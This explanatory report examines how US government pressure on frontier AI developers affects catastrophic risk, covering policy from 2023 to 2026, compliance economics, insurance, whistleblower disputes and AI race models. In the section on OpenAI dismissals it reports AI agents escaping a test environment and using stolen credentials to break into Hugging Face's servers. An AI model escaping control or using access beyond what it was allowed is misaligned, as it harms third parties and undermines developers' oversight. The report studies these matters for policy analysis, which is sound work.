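# Government leverage over frontier AI developers and its effect on catastrophic risk

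## What government leverage is and how it can change catastrophic risk

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments want to examine new models before release, to know how the companies guard against misuse and theft, and in some cases to use the models for defence and intelligence work. Government leverage is a state's ability to change what a developer does by attaching penalties or benefits to it, such as a fine or a large contract that officials can withhold.

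The United States has more leverage over frontier AI developers than any other country because most of the leading ones are American. Since 2023, federal policy has moved from collecting promises to requiring reports, then to almost no binding rules, and in 2026 to intervening in individual releases. People who worry about AI disasters disagree about whether such pressure helps. Some want much more of it, while others think the wrong kind could make a disaster more likely.

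### What counts as a frontier developer and as a catastrophe

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, introduced the term "frontier AI" for highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They chose the word "could" because many precautions have to begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Such knowledge can come late. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in an essay with the same main title, note that researchers had wide access to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for nine months before they discovered how much better it reasoned when told to think step by step.

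Legislators need a more precise definition of a frontier developer, and they have mostly based it on computing power. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred million billion billion). A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. The computing threshold is crude because, as Anderljung and Korinek point out, computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for the risk.

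Catastrophic risk, in the broad sense, is the chance that AI contributes to mass deaths, very large damage or lasting loss of human control. California's legal definition is narrower, covering foreseeable and material risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". That may be sensible in a state law about companies, but an inquiry into government pressure has to include those risks, because pressure can give the government access to powerful models.

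### US policy from 2023 to 2026

On July 21, 2023, President Biden brought seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to Washington to announce promises about AI safety. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with governments and each other. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training and that a thief would need to run it. They also promised to help outsiders report vulnerabilities, develop ways of marking AI-generated content and publish what their systems could and could not do. The fact sheet lists no penalty for breaking a promise, so compliance was largely up to each company.

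Three months later, on October 30, 2023, Biden added a legal duty by signing Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It directed the Commerce Secretary to require ongoing reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or intended to. The reports had to cover plans for training and the security around it, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find a system's flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and total computing power. Until the Commerce Secretary set other criteria, the duty applied to models trained using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

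Biden based the order on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, describes as a Cold War-era law giving the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. Companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they did, but they did not have to run particular tests, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Anderljung and Korinek wrote while the order was in force that if the Commerce Department learned a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it might have no power to stop the release. The closest existing powers, which covered emergencies, consumer protection and nuclear matters, served other purposes.

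President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, it had been the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development. California passed its own law that September. In December, Trump signed an order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome.

Federal intervention returned in 2026, less formally. *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026) reported that by May the administration was using federal contracts to influence developers and expanding voluntary testing before release. In June Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government examine new models early. That same month, the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, which restrict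 giving technology to foreign persons without a licence (Fortune, 2026). In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models early, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official said in the same report that the White House does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

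The administration has not settled on compelling developers, however. On September 29, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord under which the companies would set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the companies were already taking some of these steps (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord left open the possibility of making the steps law.

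### Demand, instrument and purpose

Arguments about these episodes often fail to distinguish what a state wants from a developer, what it can impose to get it, and why it wants it. Under Executive Order 14110, the government wanted information, imposed a legal duty to report it, and aimed to find dangers early. That duty relied on the Defense Production Act, which could also serve a very different purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that the president might use the Act to make companies accept defence contracts and to control the supply of computing power, which could amount to a ban on frontier training outside a government project. Whether the courts or Congress would accept that is contested. Support for the reporting duty is not in itself a reason to support such a takeover.

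Governments' purposes vary just as widely. California wants more safeguards, meaning the training, filters, monitoring and usage rules that limit what a model does or helps with. A government may also want fewer, which is how Anthropic sees its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Other aims have no bearing on catastrophic risk. In the December 2025 order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump objected that state laws were making companies "embed ideological bias" in their models. The order put pressure on states, but this objection concerned what models say to users, so it shouldn't count for or against safety. A measure's purpose also can't settle whether it lowers risk, because well-intended measures don't always have good effects.

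The demands themselves fall under three headings:

- Access: the June 2026 order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it.
- Oversight: a large developer in California must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.
- Economic penalties: a developer that breaks the California law faces civil penalties.

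The last heading overlaps with the instruments, since officials usually threaten a penalty to obtain something else. It belongs in the list because a developer that refuses access or oversight may lose money or business instead.

### Five ways pressure changes risk

Government pressure can change the chance of a catastrophe by affecting which safeguards developers adopt, how fast they develop AI, which developer leads, what the state learns, and how the state uses its power.

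Government leverage affects safeguards most directly. After the June 2026 export controls, according to Fortune, the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the two models returned. Much milder pressure might also work. Anderljung and Korinek suggested that a reporting duty could improve conduct simply because companies would rather answer "yes" when asked whether they follow a recognised standard. They made this conjecture two months after the order, when there was no evidence yet of changed behaviour. A government that is also a customer can instead press developers to remove limits.

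A slower pace gives testers time to find faults and defenders time to repair software that a new model could attack. But while officials delay a release to examine a finished model, its developer can keep using it internally and training the next one. Some dangers, such as theft of the weights or a model escaping control, can arise inside the company. Governments can also speed up development. On the day of the September accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology's growth.

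Catastrophic risk depends partly on which developer leads, because some companies are more careful than others. Pressure on one company gives its rivals time to catch up, and pressure on every American company may do the same for Chinese ones. Even rules that apply equally to all companies can affect which ones are able to compete. Anderljung and Korinek, who favour regulation, concede that its costs could leave fewer companies in the market, and they propose subsidies for smaller developers and antitrust enforcement to counter this.

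Information about a model is of little use to a government that cannot act on it, which was the weakness of the 2023 reporting duty. It also matters which government gets the information. In September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, could test them, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Such a rule would let American officials review models first but delay the British testers, who might notice something the Americans had missed.

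The state's own conduct can also change the risk. On June 5, 2026, Trump issued a memorandum directing security agencies to work with industry to give their staff the most advanced models. Those agencies might use them to defend hospitals and power grids, or to attack other countries' networks or watch their own citizens. It also matters who within government controls its leverage. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. The new name probably came from a September order telling agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which Giella (2026) described in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The change in reporting lines matters more than the change of name. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency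 officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the body's senior officials would move to the White House. By November, officials at the body had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) linked to concerns about independence. Closer ties may help agencies act together, but they may also make it harder for a tester to deliver findings that the president does not want.

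A single measure can improve one of these things and worsen another. The early examination of models under the June 2026 order is a small example. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that such reviews may reveal vulnerabilities and routes to abuse sooner, so the state learns more. They also bring sensitive details about the models into federal systems, which attackers may target, so the models could become less secure. Nobody has yet measured either possible effect. The balance depends on how much the reviewers find and how well they guard what they collect.

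### Where the disagreement lies

Anderljung and colleagues argue that government pressure corrects a market failure. A developer collects the revenue from a release while the public bears much of the harm if it goes wrong, so companies left to regulate themselves will protect the public too little. The high cost of training makes this problem worse, since a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to sell it widely before the safeguards are ready. Anderljung and colleagues also warn that too much regulation could hold back useful innovation.

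Trump argues that pressure distorts a race, because restraints slow whoever obeys them while competitors carry on. At the September event he described a contest with China that would have one winner and no "second place". He also said that the United States was "leading by a lot", which weakens his argument somewhat, because a country with a long lead could delay briefly and stay ahead.

Others see the state as a source of risk, because officials who gain control of powerful AI can be careless with it or use it for their own ends. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a government-run project without enough caution and security could harm national security more than private development would, and lists "internal power grabs" among the emergencies such a project should plan for. But Hastings-Woodhouse also cites RAND Corporation research suggesting that companies may be unable to protect their model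 weights from a determined foreign state without government help.

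## Why developers comply, conceal or resist

A developer that receives a government demand can comply, hide whatever would get it into trouble, or refuse openly. Its choice depends largely on what it would lose in each case. Economists have a standard way of analyzing such choices, which comes from the study of crime.

### The compliance calculation

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and money. On this view offenders don't need unusual motives, only different costs and benefits from other people. The same reasoning can be applied to a company, which complies when

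C < p × (F + L)

Here C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the government detects and punishes a breach, F is the fine, and L is the business and reputation the company would also lose.

Suppose a regulator demands a month of extra safety tests, which would cost a developer $40 million in staff time and delayed sales. (All figures here are invented.) If the developer skips the tests, there is a 20% chance that the regulator finds out. The developer would then pay a $100 million fine and lose $60 million in business. The expected cost of skipping the tests is 20% of $160 million, or $32 million, which is less than the $40 million cost of running them, so the developer skips them.

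The regulator can change that decision by hiring more inspectors or raising the fine. If the fine stays where it is, the developer complies once the chance of detection passes 25%. If the chance of detection stays at 20%, the regulator has to raise the fine above $140 million. In this example, raising the chance of detection by five percentage points has the same effect as raising the fine by 40%.

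For a company that cares only about average outcomes, any combination of detection probability and penalty with the same expected cost deters equally well. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy would be to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously, because detection uses police and court time while a fine only transfers money. At a 1% chance of detection, the developer in the example would have to face a loss of more than $4 billion to be deterred.

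Becker showed that people who like taking risks respond more to a higher chance of punishment, while people who dislike risk respond more to a heavier punishment. He cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the punishment. Those crimes included burglary and car theft, so the studies are weak evidence about how a technology company would respond.

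The calculation also ignores the fact that companies can often influence the chance of detection. Suppose that chance is 30% in the example, enough to make compliance worthwhile, but the developer can cut it to 10% by spending $5 million to keep awkward results out of its records. Concealment then has a total expected cost of $21 million, against $40 million for compliance. Heavier penalties make it more valuable to reduce the chance of detection. Each percentage point is worth $1.6 million when the total loss is $160 million, and $10 million when it is $1 billion. Large penalties therefore work best when inspectors don't have to rely on what the company chooses to write down.

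A company that refuses openly, unlike one that conceals, is betting that it can avoid the penalty even though the government knows it hasn't complied. A court might overturn the penalty, or officials might need the product too much to impose it. Some customers may even admire the refusal, which would reduce the company's lost business or turn it into a gain.

### Why bankruptcy weakens the threat

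Becker's cheap policy fails when the penalty exceeds what the offender owns. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability, which makes a firm pay after it has caused harm, with regulation, which sets rules in advance, as ways to control dangerous activities. The comparison rests on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, how likely it is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

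A developer's ability to pay matters most for catastrophes. A developer with $100 billion in assets might have a model with a 2 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. A $150 million precaution that halved this chance would be well worth it for the public, because it would cut the expected damage by $1 billion. But the developer can never pay more than $100 billion. If the law makes it pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, the precaution reduces its expected bill only from $200 million to $100 million. That saving is less than the precaution's cost, so the developer doesn't take it.

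A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it failed to take proper care, does somewhat better. Taking the precaution would then free the developer from the whole expected bill of $200 million, so the developer would have reason to buy it. If the precaution cost $300 million, the developer would refuse again, though the public would still gain. A court would also have to decide what proper care meant for a technology that few judges understand.

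Shareholders have even less to fear than the company does, since the law normally limits their losses to what they invested. Hansmann and Kraakman note in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that people generally accept that this rule encourages excessive risk-taking, but tolerate it because the rule helps companies raise capital efficiently.

Regulation is still not sufficient on its own. A developer usually knows more about its model than officials do, so it can choose precautions that a regulator would never think of. By Shavell's reasoning, this favours liability. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone. For AI, the case for rules in advance grows with the size of the possible disaster. Lawsuits can do more about ordinary harms, since a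 large company can afford to pay the damages.

### Insurance and the expectation of rescue

Governments sometimes require insurance so that those who cause harm can pay for it, as they do for drivers and for firms that transport hazardous waste. Companies with too few assets won't buy enough insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on their victims.

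*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examined whether insurers could make frontier developers safer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. Insurance can easily increase risk, since a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to be careful. Insurers can counter this by charging riskier companies more, monitoring them and refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. Trout argues that this could reduce harm on balance where companies already take too little care, and that frontier AI has several of the usual causes of such carelessness, including overconfident founders and a race for market share.

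Trout describes another cause, "charity hazard", in which a company takes less care because it expects the government to rescue it. Such a rescue would weaken the threat of both bankruptcy and fines. Charity hazard could be a serious problem for a government that buys AI for defence, because the more the government depends on a developer, the less believable its threat to let that developer fail.

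Trout recommends a narrow legal mandate requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. The mandate would bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout doubts that a jointly owned insurer of this kind would appear without government action.

Insurers' record in other industries is mixed. Trout cites critics who have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers, and even encouraging policyholders to comply superficially or hide information. Since no insurer could cover a trillion-dollar loss in full, the benefit of an insurance mandate would have to come more from the insurer's inspections than from its payouts.

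### Evidence from workplace inspections

Some of the best evidence on whether inspections work comes from workplace safety. Simple comparisons are misleading because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident, where injury rates start high and usually fall whether or not anyone visits. But between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected.

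Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 18%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said the decline lasted at least five years. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had gone out of business, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales, although they could not rule out a fall in sales of about 8%.

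A review for the US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence only "moderate", though Levine compared the study to a clinical trial. The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the agency's original draw, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The reviewers were still confident that the inspections caused at least part of the improvement, because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

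These results suggest that a routine visit can change conduct without a ruinous penalty. Fear of punishment may not be the only reason, since Levine notes that inspectors also give firms information and make them more aware of hazards. An AI inspector would have a harder job, because workplace inspectors know what a dangerous machine looks like and the firms in the study had only 34 employees on average. Injuries are common enough to count, but nobody could measure a 9% fall in the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Tests of AI inspections would have to track more frequent events, such as security breaches or faults that a company fixed before release.

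### Penalties that discourage looking

Levine and colleagues used workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find those logs incomplete and order firms to improve them, so an inspection can raise a workplace's recorded injuries even as the workplace becomes safer. Levine testified that after federal regulators imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

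Before those fines, plants had little reason to record every injury. AI developers could face a similar temptation if the law punished them for what they discovered. A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities creates evidence that it knew about them. If a bad result brings a delay or a lawsuit, while an untested model brings neither, the company is better off skipping the test. The reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order had a mild form of this weakness, since it didn't require companies to test. A company can also run the test but describe the result vaguely, or keep the discussion out of writing.

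A better-designed rule would require the test and punish companies that fail to run it or report the results, with little or no penalty for what the test finds. The government can still require a company to fix a model it has found to be dangerous before releasing it. Officials would also have to expect reported incidents to rise after a disclosure law takes effect, as they did in the factories, and avoid treating the rise as proof that AI had become more dangerous.

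American aviation has gone further by protecting people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

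AI developers could use a similar channel to report near misses, such as a model that escaped a test environment before anyone stopped it, but anonymity would be much harder to preserve. Thousands of pilots might make the same error, whereas readers of a report about an unusually capable model could narrow its source to three or four companies. The aviation system also mainly protects individuals. A developer would also want protection from lawsuits and from its customers' reactions, and a government that granted all of that would give up much of its leverage.

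### How well companies kept their promises

When breaking a promise carries no legal penalty, a company risks only its reputation and lost business. Companies will therefore probably keep the promises that take little effort or are easy for outsiders to check, and neglect the others.

The early record fits that pattern fairly well. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored 16 companies on the promises the White House began collecting in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. The researchers could judge only what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, but outsiders had no way to tell.

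A later set of promises can be partly checked. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, originally proposed such policies, so it has an interest in their success.

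The policies differ in how much they commit companies to do. METR found that nine of the 12 set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Some of the wording is loose. For example, the policy of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes procedures that the company "may utilize". All 12 policies allow later changes, which is reasonable in a fast-moving field but lets a company weaken a promise before it becomes expensive to keep. METR compared the policies' contents and did not investigate whether companies followed them. That would require access to internal decisions, which outsiders do not routinely have.

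California's 2025 law closes part of this gap by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state can now fine a developer that breaks its framework, but developers still write their own frameworks and can therefore promise less.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation, and Korbak was its technical contact with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

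OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct, including several policy violations, but gave no details. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

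The researchers give a different account, and each reports a different reason for being fired. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, and gave this reason only verbally. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang says the company objected to Wang's access to an executive's email, although OpenAI had granted that access for recruitment work and Wang had asked for it to be removed. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter on October 8, they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of a new model to the press. They also warned that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

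According to reports later that month, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI suspected its researchers of leaking model designs, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). They say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

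The public evidence can't settle the matter. Disappearing messages would help someone leak secrets, but many privacy-conscious people use them routinely. OpenAI also had reason to worry about spies, since police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. But dismissing METR's main contact soon after a critical incident could discourage other employees from being frank with auditors, even if the company had a good reason. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

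That control can extend to what Congress learns. Twenty Democratic members of the House wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 29. Citing the *New York Times*, they said two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives had reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin reports that OpenAI didn't mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from one of the members in August. The members asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

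### What whistleblower protection would change

A promise from Altman would have the same weakness as the other voluntary commitments. Legal protection for whistleblowers would do more to raise the chance of detection, and with little effort, because employees already know things that an inspector would need months to find. It would also make concealment riskier for managers, who could no longer count on fear of dismissal to keep staff quiet.

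How much whistleblower protection would have helped in the OpenAI case depends on whom the law lets employees talk to. California's 2025 law protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to nonprofit evaluators such as METR or to independent researchers. Legislators could add approved evaluators, on condition that they keep the information secure. A general right to share technical details with outsiders would be dangerous, because foreign intelligence services would want the design of a frontier model.

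The burden of proof also matters, because an employer can nearly always name some rule that a dismissed employee broke, particularly in a company with strict policies on information. Whistleblower laws often address this by requiring the employee to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have to produce its evidence about the phones, the emails and the contacts with METR, and a court could examine the sensitive parts in private.

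## How leverage changes the race between developers

A developer deciding whether to comply with a government demand has to consider that its rivals can use any delay to catch up. Pressure on one developer can also change what the others do, even if officials never contact them. A penalty that lowers catastrophic risk when every developer faces it can therefore raise that risk when only one does.

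### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, whatever precautions the losers took.

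A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility between the teams. If e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then settle on the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which gives

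s = μ / (e × n)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ / (e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. When μ = 1, the chance is 50% with two fully hostile teams and 80% with five. Halving the hostility lowers the chance to zero with two teams and 60% with five. Risk also falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

In this model, teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. When hostility and μ are both low, however, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

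When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its hostility to rivals (e), up to a maximum of 1. Slowing only the leader can therefore make disaster more likely. A fully hostile leader with a lead of 0.6 runs a 40% risk of disaster. If a government slows only that leader until its lead is 0.2, the risk rises to 80%, even though the same team still wins. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge, and a single state-led project would merge them all.

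The percentages come from the model's assumptions and are not estimates for real companies. The model also has no regulator, so nobody in it can use information to stop a dangerous project or fix a fault.

### When punishing risk-takers helps

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models races that last many rounds, in which teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most. A careful team moves at speed 1 and takes precautions that slightly reduce its payoff. A careless team skips the precautions and moves at a higher speed, s, but if it wins, it loses everything with probability p.

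Two careless teams finish s times as fast as two careful ones, so each earns s times as much per round if no disaster happens. Teams as a group therefore do better by being careful when p, a careless team's probability of disaster, is above 1 − 1/s. But a careless team racing a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness spreads unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If careless teams are 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, teams are careful without being told to be. Below 33%, they are careless and gain from it as a group. Intervention is useful between 33% and 78%, where teams end up careless even though they would all do better by being careful.

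Han and colleagues then let careful teams punish careless ones by slowing them down, which also slowed the punisher. In the middle range this reduced carelessness, sometimes even when the punisher lost as much speed as its target. Below 33%, punishment that slowed the target a lot and the punisher only a little also suppressed risk-taking that benefited the group, which the researchers call over-regulation. Rewards that sped up careful teams avoided this problem but were usually less effective in the middle range. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows the risk and punishment when it is clearly high.

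*To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced the underlying model, included a chance of a careless team being caught in any round. When Han and colleagues added this detection and took away the offender's income for that round, their conclusions did not change, because the final prize was so much larger, and only changes in speed mattered. A fine that is small compared with the value of leading in AI might also have little effect, while an order that delays a release could have a large one.

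The warning about over-regulation fits ordinary product failures much better than catastrophes, because in this model the careless team loses its winnings in a disaster and nobody else is harmed. A company might reasonably take a 33% risk of losing its own product, but not a 33% risk of mass deaths. Counting the losses of bystanders would shrink the range in which carelessness is worthwhile, perhaps to almost nothing.

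A follow-up, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), let teams promise each other to be careful and accept punishment if they broke the promise. Teams that made no promise could take risks freely, but the typical committed team was careful only with partners that had also committed. This reduced carelessness in the middle range without suppressing useful risk-taking at low risk, whether the other team or an outside institution did the punishing. California's 2025 law is similar in that the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. For catastrophic risk, though, the freedom to stay out is a serious weakness, because the developer that refuses to promise may be the most dangerous one.

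### Later models and an experiment

More recent work disagrees about whether fear of a catastrophe would slow companies down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, in which the winner takes nearly everything. In the model, a catastrophe would hit a company whether it or its rival caused it, so the size of the danger does not affect the decision to deploy. But greater danger widens the range of conditions in which a rational company deploys a system that it expects to do it more harm than good.

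*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that a disaster would end companies' profits for good. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that is slower than full speed. Both firms risk disaster whenever the leading AI is ahead of safety knowledge. Firms that are level with each other pause if their AI is only a little ahead of safety knowledge, but race if it is far ahead. This is because the model assumes that each further step adds less danger than the one before, so firms that are already deep in danger gain less by stopping. If that is right, government pressure will work better early, and a government that waits for unmistakable danger may find companies harder to restrain.

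*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that in this kind of model, hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when capabilities are unknown, but the teams in their model have no agreement to keep. Knowing a rival's strength encourages companies to cut corners when they are competing without an agreement, but it lets them check for cheating when they have agreed to slow down. A government that makes developers reveal their capabilities should therefore worry more about the effect on the race if it has no common limit to enforce.

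A developer that loses ground to a one-sided penalty may cut corners wherever the penalty doesn't apply, a risk that simple models leave out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. This evidence is only suggestive, because running a company is very different from playing a short game in a study.

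### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, two firms, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. Each can go fast or be careful. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time, but going fast reduces a firm's payoff by 10.

Going fast raises A's expected payoff from 50 to 70 (80% of 100, minus the cost of 10) if B is careful, and from 20 to 40 if B also goes fast. Going fast gains A 20 either way, and B faces the same choice, so both go fast and expect 40 each, although they would expect 50 each if both were careful. An expected penalty of 25 for going fast, such as a one-in-four chance of a fine of 100, outweighs the gain of 20 and makes both firms careful.

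Suppose the winner's AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if the winner is careful, 10% if A wins by going fast, and 20% if B wins by going fast.

| Firms facing the penalty | What the firms do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both go fast | 15% |
| Both | Both are careful | 2% |
| Only A | A is careful, B goes fast | 16.4% |
| Only B | B is careful, A goes fast | 8.4% |

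Penalising only A makes A safer but raises B's chance of winning to 80%. B's wins carry a 20% risk, so they contribute 16 percentage points to the total risk, and A's wins add another 0.4. Penalising only B cuts the risk nearly in half. Pressure on one firm can therefore work well if that firm is the less careful one.

Penalising A alone increases the overall risk only because B is much more dangerous than A and speed is decisive. It would reduce the risk if B's risk when going fast were below about 15.3%, or if a fast firm beat a careful one less than about 72% of the time.

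The example also assumes that only the winner's AI is dangerous, which poorly fits an industry where several companies release powerful models within weeks of each other. Suppose instead that both firms release their models and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 28% when both go fast and 21.6% when only A is careful, so penalising A helps even though B is the more dangerous firm. The argument against one-sided pressure is therefore weaker when many developers' models are in use at once than when one winner would shut out everyone else.

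The assumption that the firms ignore their own losses from a catastrophe matters less. Even if a catastrophe wiped out the winner's prize, both firms would still go fast, although B's gain from racing against a careful rival would fall from 20 to 5.

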